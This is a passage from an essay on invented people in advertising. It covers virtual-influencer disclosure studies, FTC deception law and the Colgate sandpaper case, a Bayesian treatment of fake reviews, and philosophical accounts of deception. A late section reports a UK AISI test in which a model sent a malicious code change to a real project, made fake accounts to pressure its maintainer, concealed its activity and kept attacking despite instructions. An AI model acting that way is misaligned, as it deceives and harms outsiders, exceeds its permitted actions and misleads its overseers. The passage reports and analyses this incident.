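Many experiments on disclosure concern virtual influencers like Lil Miquela. *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers* (Chu, Looi and Liu, 2026) combined the results of 46 experiments. It found that people had less favourable attitudes towards virtual influencers and their messages than towards human ones, but it found no such gap in people's intentions or behaviour. Virtual influencers were about as persuasive as humans when they had many followers, and less persuasive when they had few or the number was hidden.

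The same researchers had presented a larger analysis the year before. *Integrating frameworks in human-computer interaction* (Looi, Chu and Liu, 2025) covered 75 experiments with 27,711 participants and found virtual influencers generally less persuasive, mainly in how people perceived and felt about them. The two analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent analyses would be. *A meta analysis of the effectiveness of social media influencers* (2025) pooled 135 experiments and also found virtual influencers less effective than other social media influencers.

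*How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* (2026) pooled 76 studies totalling 64,545 participants and found that the more human-like a virtual influencer is, the more people intend to buy. It found no effect of follower numbers on purchase intention, which doesn't fit easily with Chu and colleagues' result. It doesn't compare virtual influencers with human ones, but it suggests why a company would want its invented people to look real.

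These analyses can't isolate the effect of believing that someone exists. Replacing a human influencer with a virtual one changes the picture as well as the viewer's beliefs. Some participants may also not have realised that a realistic character was virtual, in which case equal purchase intentions would show that the illusion worked rather than that people didn't care. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* makes the related point that studies which swap real images for synthetic ones don't control what viewers believe. A better test keeps the influencer the same and changes only what participants are told about her.

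### Changing only the label

*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment of this kind with more than 1.8 million consumers. More human-like influencers drew more engagement. Disclosing that an influencer was AI-generated reduced both clicks on the advert's link and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of video. The drop was largest for highly realistic characters.

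The larger drop for lifelike characters suggests that viewers were more likely to have taken them for human beings. If people simply disliked AI, we might expect a label to put them off cartoonish characters about as much. In an accompanying online experiment, the researchers traced the drop to violated expectations and the bad feeling that followed. But among people with prior experience of virtual influencers, labelled realistic characters drew more engagement than less human-like ones. Those people may not have expected the characters to be human.

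The experiment measured real behaviour, which is much better than asking people what they would do, but clicks and three-second views are weak evidence about purchases. A label may also make people notice that they are looking at an advert.

The label's visibility also matters. *Disclosing the virtual nature of virtual influencers* (2025) describes two online experiments with American women aged 18 to 34 who used Instagram, 245 in the first and 429 in the second. Participants found a prominently labelled virtual influencer less credible than either a subtly labelled one or a human influencer. Lower credibility went with a worse opinion of the brand and less intention to buy. Comparisons between the subtly labelled influencer and the human one gave mixed results.

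The obvious explanation is that fewer people notice a subtle label or understand it. If so, advertisers have a reason to choose the label that informs the fewest people. The result also helps in assessing a company's claim that a small "virtual creator" tag proves customers didn't mind. If customers never took in the tag, their purchases can't show that they accepted a virtual creator.

### Finding out late

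Followers of JT LeRoy and the Damascus blogger learned the truth only after they had become attached. Two sets of experiments recreate this on a small scale. Participants give their opinions, learn that the influencer is virtual and then give their opinions again.

Muniz, Stewart and Magalhães (2024), in *Are they humans or are they robots?*, ran two such experiments in the United States, with 75 and 101 participants, and one in Brazil with 83. After the disclosure, participants saw the influencer as less human and therefore less credible, which reduced their trust in the brand. In Brazil, the researchers found that the influencer seemed less human but did not find the resulting drop in brand trust, though they could easily have missed a modest one with so small a sample.

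*The AI disclosure effect* (2025), a thesis, tested 364 Americans from Generation Z. Participants saw an influencer with no disclosure, subtle disclosure or explicit disclosure, and answered questions about trust, expertise and willingness to engage. They then learned that the influencer was artificial and answered the same questions again. Late disclosure lowered all three ratings.

When people answer the same questions before and after a revelation, they may guess what the researcher expects and change their answers to fit. Some of the drop in trust could also be annoyance at having been fooled, which would show that people dislike deception but not whether the influencer's existence had mattered to them beforehand. The prominent label in the Instagram experiments helps a little with this second problem, because it lowered credibility among people who could see it from the start and had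 less reason to feel fooled.

A general dislike of AI remains a possible explanation. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same sunscreen clip and telling a third of viewers that the woman is a customer, a third that she is a paid actress who has never used the cream, and a third that she is AI-generated. If viewers reacted as badly to the actress as to the AI, the lack of a real customer would explain the drop. If they reacted badly only when told she was AI-generated, the drop would have more to do with the technology.

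Participants in these experiments had known the influencer for only minutes. Someone who had written to the Ohio nurse for six months would have more to lose, so the drops may understate the effect of late discovery on people with a long attachment.

### When a label changes nothing

In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, some participants read that an expert AI had written the policy message, others read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no author. The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Participants who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, a difference that chance could easily explain. They moved about as much as those who saw no label.

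In the group with the human label, 89.3% believed that a human had written the message, although GPT-4o had written all of them. In the group with the AI label, 94.6% correctly believed that an AI had written it. The labels gave the two groups opposite beliefs about the author, yet their opinions on the policies shifted by similar amounts. People can hold a false belief that doesn't change their response, so researchers have to ask about beliefs separately.

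The experiment doesn't rule out a small effect either. It had enough participants for a good chance of detecting a three-point difference, and the uncertainty range for the estimate runs from 2.89 points less persuasion with the AI label to 0.80 points more. When the researchers excluded people who hadn't believed the labels, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

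*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes other experiments that found a penalty for disclosing AI involvement. In one, participants found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written than when they were labeled as human-written. In another, people rated an adviser they knew to be an AI as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. The survey also covers a study in which there was little or no penalty when messages were matched to the reader's personality.

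The kind of message probably explains some of the disagreement. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately used evidence-based arguments, which readers can assess without knowing who wrote them, and they suggest that a penalty might appear if AI messages relied on personal stories. The kettle review and the sunscreen clip both rely on personal stories. "I have used this kettle every day for a month" is a reason to buy it only if somebody has. If disclosure makes people less trusting of such a message or less willing to buy, that is evidence the customer's existence mattered to them, which bears on what consumer law calls materiality. If nothing changes, they may still have believed she was real and bought the kettle for its price.

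## Ask whether the person's existence matters to the decision

The best defence of the kettle review is that the kettle is as good as the review says. It boils in two minutes, it pours without dripping, and most people who buy it like it. A shopper who trusted Maria Lopez of Leeds now owns the kettle that the review described. She is wrong about who wrote the review, but the seller can fairly ask how that mistake has harmed her.

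People who use this defence admit the deception but deny that it mattered. American courts have long dealt with this argument, most famously in a case about a television advertisement that appeared to show sandpaper being shaved.

### The FTC's test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive commercial practices. In a 1983 letter to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) drew together its past cases and set three conditions for deception:

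- There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
- It must be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product.

Unlike the philosophers' definition of deceiving, this test doesn't require anyone to be fooled. The FTC also requires materiality, so a company can deceive people in the ordinary sense about something too unimportant to violate the FTC's standard.

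The second condition protects sellers from foolish misreadings. The FTC's example is a customer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But it is reasonable to see text under "customer reviews" and conclude that a customer wrote it. The seller can't defend itself by arguing that wary shoppers discount all reviews, because more than one interpretation can be reasonable. The FTC also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it.

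When the FTC decides whether a deception is material, it does not ask whether people's preferences are justified. It treats injury and materiality as the same thing, since a deception injures consumers if they would have chosen differently without it. A shopper who bought the kettle purely for its price was therefore not injured, but the review can still be material if it is likely to sway other people.

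The FTC presumes that express claims are material, partly because businesses rarely pay to advertise things that nobody cares about. "I have used this kettle every day for a month" is an express claim. The silent sunscreen clip only implies its claim. The FTC will infer that an implied claim is material if there is evidence that the seller meant to make it. A written instruction to make the clip look like a customer's own video would be good evidence of that. Without such evidence, the FTC may need a consumer survey, credible testimony or proof that people pay more for products with the advertised feature. A company can try to rebut the presumption, for instance with an experiment showing that disclosure didn't change what people bought.

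The same test is still in use. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says the FTC's proposed policy statement on AI, published in July 2026, applies it to a new category of product. Sayyed (2026), in a comment on the proposal, objected that the agency was presuming materiality without the evidence expected for implied claims under its 1983 letter. Anyone who condemns a silent clip is likely to face the same objection. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, threw out an FTC order against the software company Intuit because an administrative law judge had heard the deceptive-advertising claim. The ruling limits who may decide such cases but does not change the definition of deception.

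### Shaving sandpaper

In 1959 Colgate-Palmolive and its advertising agency, Ted Bates, released three one-minute television commercials for a shaving cream called Rapid Shave. The announcer promised to prove the cream's moisturising power. A hand put the cream on what looked like tough, dry sandpaper, and a razor immediately shaved the surface clean in one stroke.

Real sandpaper of that kind had to soak for about 80 minutes before anyone could shave it. The commercials instead used a sheet of plexiglass with sand on it. Colgate had a technical excuse for the prop, because real sandpaper would have looked like plain coloured paper on televisions of the time.

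The FTC's hearing examiner decided that neither the soaking time nor the prop was material, and dismissed the complaint. The commissioners overruled him in December 1961. They concluded that the hidden prop would have been deceptive even if sandpaper could be shaved exactly as shown. An appeals court agreed with them about the soaking time but twice refused to enforce their order about props. By the time the case reached the US Supreme Court, Colgate had conceded on the soaking time, and only the prop was in dispute.

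Chief Justice Warren (1965), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, separated three things that the commercials told viewers:

1. Rapid Shave can shave sandpaper.
2. Someone has carried out an experiment that confirms this.
3. The viewer is watching that experiment.

The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the first two were true, but the third was plainly false. Colgate and Bates argued that buyers care only about a product's own qualities, so a falsehood about anything else can't be material. The Court disagreed and held that misrepresenting any fact is deceptive if it materially induces people to buy.

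Warren pointed to earlier cases in which buyers had got good products. A seller may not invent a higher "usual" price, even if the goods are worth what the customer pays, or hide that goods are reprocessed, even if they are as good as new. In such cases the seller thinks buyers have an annoying or irrational habit, uses a falsehood to get around it, and expects them to be happy with what they receive. Warren counted the wish to have a claim verified among these habits. The kettle seller likewise reasons that shoppers insist on reading reviews and that the kettle deserves good ones, so the seller supplies them.

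He also compared the hidden prop to a false testimonial. In both, the seller has told the public that they can rely on "something other than his word". Warren thought it made no difference whether that was a celebrity's word, a testing agency's or the viewer's own eyes. Maria is neither a celebrity nor an expert, but customers have a different advantage as witnesses because they have used the kettle and gain nothing from its sale.

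The kettle review makes three claims that closely match Warren's: the kettle is good, customers have used it and found it good, and one of those customers wrote the review. A seller with plenty of satisfied buyers can prove the first two. The third is still false, and in the sandpaper case a false third claim was enough to make the ad deceptive.

### The appeals court's contrary view

The appeals court had sided with the advertisers on props. In *Colgate-Palmolive Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Aldrich (1962) argued that viewers buy the product, not the prop, so they suffer no injury if the product looks and performs exactly as it did on screen. He imagined a prominent person who truly loves a brand of iced tea but drinks coloured water in the commercial because real tea loses its colour on camera, and viewers learn nothing false about the tea.

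In a second opinion under the same title, Aldrich (1963) argued that even a genuine filmed test leaves viewers relying on the advertiser. Companies record their commercials in advance, so viewers must take the company's word that the test works every time and that the filmed one was not a rare success. He saw little difference between trusting the company about that and trusting it that a prop gives an accurate picture.

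Independent evidence still has some value when it depends partly on the seller. If a shop displays only the reviews from its five happiest customers, they prove less than five chosen at random. But they still show that five people used the kettle and liked it, which five invented reviews do not.

Aldrich also doubted that anyone could draw a workable line between a test and a mere display. In one of his examples, a patient in a medicine advert smiles after swallowing a dose. If the patient is a young child, viewers may take the smile for a spontaneous reaction, so it is unclear whether the advert shows a test. The sunscreen advert raises the same problem with an adult. Viewers could see the woman's smile as an actress's performance or as evidence that the cream feels pleasant, and the shaky phone-camera style encourages them to see it as evidence.

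Aldrich defended props but not invented testimonials. In a footnote to the 1962 opinion, he agreed that publishing a testimonial nobody sent is unfair, even if the advertiser's sales make it obvious that many customers are satisfied. He would therefore have rejected the kettle seller's argument.

He contrasted this with an advertiser who recopies a genuine testimonial because the original ink won't photograph. Suppose a real customer wrote that the sunscreen didn't sting her eyes, and the company generated a woman to speak her words. Viewers would be wrong about whom they were seeing, but right that a customer had reported this experience. That is much closer to recopying a letter than to making one up. This would change if the synthetic woman's flawless skin suggested a result the customer had never reported.

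In an older case, *Northam Warren Corporation v. Federal Trade Com'n*, the court was similarly relaxed about paid testimonials. It thought the public was unlikely to believe that endorsers worked for nothing, and that true testimonials deceived nobody. American rules on disclosing payment are stricter now. The court's reasoning also depended on the endorser honestly holding the opinion, which Maria can't do because she has no opinions.

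The Supreme Court accepted that many props are harmless. The appeals court had seen no difference between the sandpaper commercial and one that praised ice cream while showing a scoop of something else. Warren answered that the FTC's order did not cover a commercial in which actors happily eat mashed potato in place of ice cream, because the advertiser is not offering the potato as proof of anything. The order would cover a commercial that invited viewers to see the ice cream's rich texture and full colour for themselves, and perhaps to compare it with a rival's, because viewers would then be relying on the potato to judge the ice cream.

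### What five reviews prove

A short calculation shows what a shopper loses when the reviews are invented. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, in the form that works with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the kettle is good ÷ chance of the evidence if it is poor)

Suppose that the shopper starts with no idea whether the kettle is good, so her odds are even, or 1 to 1. Suppose also that 80% of customers would write a satisfied review of a good kettle, while 40% would write one even of a poor kettle, because some people are easy to please. A satisfied review is then twice as likely if the kettle is good, so it doubles the odds. If five customers reach their opinions independently and all are satisfied, the odds become:

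1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

Odds of 32 to 1 are a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

Now suppose the seller wrote all five reviews and would have written them whether or not the kettle was good. Five glowing reviews were certain to appear either way, so the fraction in the formula is 1 and the odds should stay even. The shopper thinks she has a 97% chance of getting a good kettle, but her evidence supports only 50%. If three of the reviews were genuine and two invented, the odds of a good kettle would be 8 to 1, or about 89%.

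The difference can easily change a decision. Say a good kettle would leave her £10 better off than not buying, and a poor one £30 worse off. She should then buy only if the chance of a good one is above 75%. At 97%, she gains about £8.80 on average by buying, and at 50% she loses £10 on average. The invented reviews have led her to buy when she otherwise wouldn't have.

Although the kettle is good, the seller can't claim that the reviews led the shopper to the truth, because a seller with a poor kettle would have posted the same five and she had no way to tell the two shops apart. She got a good kettle by luck. The claim would hold only if sellers of good kettles were more likely to invent reviews, and there is little reason to expect that. Sellers of poor kettles probably need them more. If they were twice as likely to post a batch of fakes, a shopper who recognised the batch should lower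 even odds of a good kettle to 1 to 2. She should also count the batch as one piece of evidence rather than five, since one seller's decision produced all five reviews.

The shopper is missing an independent witness, meaning someone who could have disliked the kettle and said so. If a real customer named Jane signs her review "Maria Lopez", it still doubles the odds as much as any other customer's review would. But the odds don't change if a real Maria Lopez who has never used the kettle is paid £5 to praise it. A real name and face therefore don't guarantee a witness, but an invented customer can never be one, because she could not have been disappointed.

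Invented reviews also make honest ones weaker evidence. Suppose 1,000 shops sell good kettles and 1,000 sell poor ones, and each shop displays its first five reviews. Suppose also that one shop in ten writes its own reviews, all glowing. The table uses the same 80% and 40% as before.

| | Good kettle | Poor kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Shops that invent five glowing reviews | 100 | 100 |
| Honest shops whose first five customers are all satisfied | 295 | 9 |
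| All shops with five glowing reviews | 395 | 109 |

A shopper who sees five glowing reviews and knows these figures should put the chance that the kettle is good at 395 in 504, or about 78%. If every shop were honest, the chance would be 97%. The 295 honest shops with good kettles earned their reviews but get much less credit for them. Dennett had this kind of harm in mind when he compared fake people to counterfeit money.

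The doubling is only an assumption, and real reviews often deserve less weight. Reviews from five friends of the seller are not independent, and neither are reviews from five customers who copied the star ratings already on the page. Reviews also matter less when buyers can easily judge a product for themselves. The FTC looks closely before bringing a deception case over an inexpensive product that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because the seller depends on repeat customers. This reasoning applies less to kettles, which people buy less often, and to sunscreen, because buyers can't easily measure how well it blocks ultraviolet light.

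### When buyers care about the person

An invented person can also matter to buyers for reasons unrelated to evidence. In the videos that Which? examined, viewers bought cardigans from a boy more to help a struggling maker than because he vouched for their quality. Even if a flawless hand-knitted cardigan had arrived, their money would not have gone to the boy they meant to help.

The Supreme Court's reasoning also covers this. Quoting an earlier decision, Warren wrote that people have a right to prefer goods from a particular maker, and that an equally good article from somewhere else does not satisfy that right. The FTC also cites a legal commentary on the importance ordinary people attach to "more-or-less sentimental considerations". So in the AI videos of bullied teenagers selling Christian clothing, the teenagers would probably still have been material even if the clothes had arrived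 and matched the pictures, because helping them was the reason given for buying.

Dating app customers are paying mostly for access to other people. If Goose did fill its app with invented men, which it denies, it would be clear without a survey that the men who joined cared whether the others were real.

### People in the background

Suppose an advert shows the kettle on a kitchen counter, with an AI-generated man reading a newspaper at the table behind it. Viewers may well believe that a camera filmed a man. That belief is false but reasonable, and it is unlikely to be material. If they think about him at all, they will assume he is a hired extra with no view on kettles. Learning that software made him would give them no new reason to doubt the product, whereas learning the truth about Maria would.

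Some viewers might still refuse to buy from a company that replaces actors with software. If enough people felt this way, the man's existence could be material, since the FTC doesn't ask whether preferences are justified. But because the advert makes no claim about him, the FTC would probably want evidence, such as a survey showing that people would choose another kettle if they knew he wasn't real.

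The advertising industry makes roughly the same distinction. In January 2026 the IAB (2026), a trade body for online advertising, asked for consumer-facing labels only where AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about authenticity, identity or representation. PPC Land (2026) reports that the August revision requires a label for a photorealistic AI influencer in a paid advert, but exempts incidental AI-generated figures in crowds and backgrounds if their authenticity is not material to the message. Caroline Giegerich, who led the work, gave a modern equivalent of the mashed potato example when she told AdExchanger that nobody labels a cereal advert for using glue as milk.

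The IAB's framework is voluntary, and its members have money at stake. The framework cites research in which disclosing AI cut clicks on adverts by 31.5%. Its exemptions therefore show what advertisers prefer not to label, and are weak evidence of what consumers care about. But one of its criteria is useful, which is whether AI affects "social proof", the trade's term for signs that other people use or like a product.

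By that criterion, people in the background can matter a great deal. A restaurant advert might fill every table with synthetic diners, and viewers could reasonably conclude that the place is popular. A nameless model in an advert for wrinkle cream may say nothing, but if the advertiser presents her smooth skin as the result of using the cream, the generated skin is fake proof, as the plexiglass was. Even the man with the newspaper could become material if the advertiser moved him from the kitchen table to a long queue outside the kettle shop.

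## Decide who deceived, and whether intention is needed

Suppose a marketer at the kettle shop types "five customer quotes" into a chatbot, and the chatbot writes five, including one attributed to Maria Lopez of Leeds. The marketer only wants filler text to see how a new page will look. A colleague finds the page, assumes the quotes came from customers, and publishes it. Shoppers believe the quotes and buy kettles.

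Under the traditional definition, a deceiver must intend to cause the false belief and believe that it is false. The marketer knew that no customer had written the quotes but didn't intend shoppers to see them. Her colleague intended shoppers to believe the quotes but believed them himself. Maria doesn't exist, so she intended nothing, and philosophers dispute whether a chatbot can intend anything. The shop gave its customers a false belief, yet under this definition nobody deceived them.

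Few fake reviews are created so innocently, but anyone judging a case still has to identify a deceiver or decide that the case doesn't need one.

### What each party would have to intend

The person who writes the prompt deceives shoppers if she expects them to read the result and wants them to believe a customer wrote it. The prompt alone isn't enough to show her intention, since a novelist or a page designer could also ask for "five customer quotes". Pasting the text under "customer reviews" is much better evidence.

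The marketer might reply that she only wanted to sell kettles and never thought about whether anyone would believe Maria was real. Whether this excuse works depends on what "intentionally" means. Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, consider a narrow reading, on which a person must have had the particular falsehood in mind, but they prefer a broader one. On the broader reading, a person also intends a result if it follows from what she had in mind, she reasonably ought to have known that it would, and knowing it would not have stopped her. In their example, Gary makes fun of Harry to make him look like a fool, without considering that Harry will be embarrassed. Gary still embarrasses Harry intentionally, because a moment's thought would have told him that Harry would be embarrassed, and he would have gone ahead anyway. The marketer's excuse also fails if she would have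 posted the quotes regardless, because a customer's praise can hardly sway shoppers who don't believe the customer exists.

The business that publishes the quotes is harder to judge because its knowledge may be spread among its staff. An owner who orders fake reviews, or recognises them and leaves them up, deceives shoppers. An owner who deliberately avoids asking where they came from does not deceive under the traditional definition, but does under the looser version that Thomas Carson discusses. Flattery and Miller would also call him dishonest if he is indifferent to the truth. They follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in calling this bullshitting, which typically means trying to get people to do something without caring whether one's claims are true.

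A toolmaker usually knows nothing about the kettle. It may foresee that some customers will misuse a general writing tool without intending that misuse. A company that sells synthetic "customers" and promises that viewers won't notice has a much weaker defence, because its product works only if viewers are fooled. The FTC's case against the toolmaker Rytr tested how far a supplier's responsibility extends.

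To be the deceiver, the model would need something like a belief that no customer exists and an intention to make shoppers think one does. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, holds that anything capable of deception must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. A chatbot that writes five quotes on request doesn't obviously have a goal that shoppers' beliefs would serve. It may not even have information about whether the quotes are for a shop or a play.

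### Sharing a fake when nobody real is in it

Flattery and Miller's main argument concerns fakes of real people. They count an action as dishonest if someone intentionally distorts the facts as she sees them, in a context she understands to be factual. Their central example is Chuck, who puts a public figure's face into a pornographic film and posts it on a forum, partly because he wants viewers to think it is genuine. Posting it is dishonest, and so is making it for that purpose. They lean towards saying that he would not have been dishonest if he had made it only for himself, since he would not have distorted the facts *to* anyone. By that reasoning, the marketer who generated filler text did nothing dishonest.

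Another user, Ed, then shares the video. If he knows it is fake and wants others to believe it, sharing it resembles lying. If he doesn't care whether it is real, he is bullshitting. If he thinks it is genuine, he is not being dishonest, although sharing it may be wrong for other reasons. The same distinctions apply to an agency, a brand and a platform that each pass on the sunscreen advert.

Something done for a good cause can still be dishonest. A malaria charity released a video in which David Beckham appeared to speak nine languages, although he had spoken only English. Flattery and Miller call this partly dishonest, because the charity knowingly misrepresented what Beckham had said, even though its message was true. They don't conclude that the video was wrong, since dishonesty can sometimes be justified.

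Their analysis applies even when no real person is depicted. The definition of dishonesty mentions only facts, and one of the examples is a salesman who misrepresents a car by painting over its rusty roof. The company behind the sunscreen advert similarly distorts the facts about who filmed the clip and whether anyone had used the cream. Dana's own complaint does not carry over, because most of the facts that Chuck distorts are about her, including what she did, what her body looks like and whether she agreed to be filmed, and no such facts exist about the sunscreen woman.

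This also applies to labels. Flattery and Miller think someone who shares a labelled fake probably avoids dishonesty if she adds the label to prevent deception and believes it will work. Chuck would still be dishonest if he added a label only to stay out of legal trouble and hoped some viewers would miss it. A sunscreen company would also be dishonest if it expected other users to crop out its label before the clip reached the rest of its intended audience.

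On this account, dishonesty depends on what the sharer believes, so someone can sometimes fool an audience without being dishonest. Flattery and Miller accept that if most people came to distrust recordings, someone who knew this could share a deepfake without dishonesty. They doubt this will happen soon. But a marketer might post fake reviews because he sincerely and wrongly thinks everybody already treats online reviews as fiction. He wouldn't be dishonest on their definition, because he doesn't believe he is in a factual context, but shoppers would be as mistaken as if he had set out to fool them.

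### Tarsney's definition by effect

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes judging AI-generated statements by their effect on the audience, regardless of anyone's intent. On his definition, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the reader's beliefs further from those she would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the available information relevant to the question and had enough time to think about it.

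For a yes-or-no question, suppose the reader starts with probability *p*, the statement moves her to *r*, and in semi-ideal conditions she would endorse *q*. The statement is then deceptive if it tends to produce this result:

|r − q| > |p − q|

The earlier shopper's confidence in the kettle rose from 50% to 97% after she read five invented reviews. If full information would add only the fact that the seller wrote them, she would endorse 50%. The reviews moved her 47 points away from the right figure, so they are deceptive about the kettle.

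Now suppose that published laboratory tests would make her 95% sure that the kettle is good. The reviews have then brought her to within 2 points of that figure, from 45 points away, so they are not deceptive about the kettle's quality. They can still be deceptive about who wrote them. If their wording and signatures make her 90% sure that customers wrote them, up from 20%, when full information would reduce that to almost zero, they have moved her the wrong way. Tarsney's definition therefore applies to each belief separately, which suits reviews that describe the kettle accurately but mislead her about their author.

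#### Why AI should meet a stricter standard

Tarsney gives two main reasons for leaving intention out. First, people disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions, and even if they agreed, they would struggle to tell which ones a particular system has. Second, and more importantly, a system that persuades people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever it believes or intends, if anything.

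Tarsney also thinks ordinary standards are too lenient for AI. We let a carmaker advertise its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Such omissions do limited damage among humans, because we know roughly how other people mislead us and nobody is vastly better at it than the rest. But an AI system can tailor messages to millions of readers and write huge numbers of product reviews, and future systems may persuade people very effectively without saying anything false. Drawing on work by Owain Evans and colleagues, he adds that strict rules may be easier to enforce against AI than against people, since we can monitor AI more closely and have less reason to protect its freedom to lie.

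#### Objections

One objection is that Tarsney has defined misleading rather than deceiving, since people can mislead others by accident. The colleague who published the filler quotes made a mistake, and it seems unfair to call him a deceiver. Tarsney could largely agree. He describes deception as a form of "misleadingness" and is proposing a standard for AI-generated statements, so he can call the page deceptive without accusing the colleague of anything. He also allows that mental states may matter to whether an AI system deserves blame.

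A harder problem is that people in semi-ideal conditions may still reason badly. Someone could read every study of sunscreen and still conclude that it is poison. An accurate statement that it is safe would move her away from the belief she would endorse, so Tarsney's definition seems to make the truth deceptive for her. He deliberately keeps the standard this undemanding because if developers or regulators could decide what people ought to believe, they might let an AI system hide evidence of vaccine side effects to make people rightly confident in vaccines.

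For invented people, the most serious objection concerns the word "available". Tarsney means information available to humanity as a whole, such as public records, and a careful seller's prompt is not public. A shopper who studied everything in the public record might still conclude that Maria was probably a real customer. The review would then have moved the shopper towards the belief she would endorse, so an invented reviewer could pass the test because the seller hid the invention well.

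Tarsney's proposals would partly fix this. He suggests that AI-generated content should carry a record of the model, the prompt and the unedited output, perhaps through a code that readers can scan. A shopper who scanned the code and found "five customer quotes" in the prompt would know that the quotes were AI-generated. But this works only if sellers comply, and sellers who invent customers have the least reason to comply.

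A simpler fix is to compare the shopper's belief with the truth. Tarsney avoids this because someone else would have to judge what is true, which is risky in politics or medicine, but judging whether a customer wrote a review seldom carries that risk. We can keep his focus on effects and ask whether the review tends to make shoppers falsely believe that a customer wrote it. Researchers can test this with much less effort than his full standard, which he estimates would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model. The disclosure experiments already make this comparison on a small scale.

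### When the model invents the people itself

In the kettle example, a human asked for the customers, but in July 2026 an AI model made up several people without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set a cybersecurity exercise in which models had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

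UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs of the exercise. In 10 of them, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, and nine of those 10 involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a software project unconnected with the exercise. It then created fake accounts and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

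AISI wrote that nobody had told the model to deceive, and that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". It also accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the model to treat the exercise as impossible within the rules, but it also misbehaved when the instructions were correct.

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated replay of the incident. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that continuing would be harmful and against the rules. When they let it carry on with the task, it continued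 the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly concludes that its approach is acceptable. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons didn't support this. For example, it inferred that he was an AI agent from signs that he used AI coding tools. In its assessment, Anthropic calls the episode "a serious failure of alignment", according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes another phrase from the assessment, "a severe form of dishonesty".

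On the traditional definition, the model at least attempted to deceive, if it had intentions. We don't know whether the maintainer ever believed the accounts belonged to separate people, so the attempt may have failed. The case that the model intended to deceive is fairly strong, because the accounts were useful only for making support for the change look genuine, and the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless when someone questioned the change in public.

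The model's beliefs are much less clear. If it thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its fake supporters might have been closer to a bluff in a game. The replays weaken that excuse, because evidence that he was real changed the model's answers but not its actions. They also support Tarsney's point that an AI system's beliefs are hard to establish, since what this model believed seems to depend on whether one questions it or watches it work.

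AISI's staff didn't want anyone to mislead the maintainer, and there is no sign that Anthropic's did. If models have no intentions, then nobody tried to deceive him, even though several invented people lobbied him. We can avoid this odd result either by accepting that a model's goal-directed behaviour is enough for intention or by judging the messages by their likely effect.

### Blame and protection

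Intention matters most when we decide whom to blame or punish. A marketer who invents customers to fool shoppers has done something worse than a colleague who trusts her filler text, even if the same number of people buy the kettle. When assigning blame, the broader reading of "intentionally" is better than the narrow one, and indifference should count as well. Otherwise a business could avoid blame by ordering reviews from a supplier and never asking whether the customers are real.

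The effect on audiences is a better test than intention when the aim is to protect them. A shopper needs a false review taken down whether or not anyone meant to fool her, and a regulator who had to prove intention first would leave it up for longer. The EU's labelling rules use a test for deep fakes that doesn't depend on what the maker intended. A model's stated reasons would also be a poor basis for protection. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that motivated reasoning can make a model's harmful actions look justified and so mislead the systems that monitor it.

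Responsibility can also extend to parties who deceived nobody. AISI did not deceive the maintainer, but it gave the model internet access without monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened. It has since changed its procedures. Anthropic trained the model and is responsible for how it behaves under pressure. In the kettle case, the shop is best placed to check that each quote came from a customer, and it remains fully responsible for doing so even if an agency or a toolmaker was also careless.

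## Apply the law on invented reviewers and customers

Since 21 October 2024, a US FTC rule on reviews and testimonials (16 CFR Part 465) has expressly prohibited businesses from inventing reviewers. When the FTC announced the rule, it gave "AI-generated fake reviews" as its example of reviews by someone who does not exist.

The kettle review would have been illegal even before the rule, because the FTC Act already banned deceptive practices. Some critics therefore called the rule unnecessary. The FTC (2024) replied that the rule would make enforcement easier and deter more sellers. In 2021 the Supreme Court had ended the agency's quickest way to get refunds for consumers. Where no rule applies, the FTC must now win an administrative case and then prove fraudulent or dishonest conduct in a separate lawsuit to get refunds. When a business breaks a rule, the FTC can seek refunds in a single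 lawsuit and also ask for civil penalties.

### What counts as a review or testimonial

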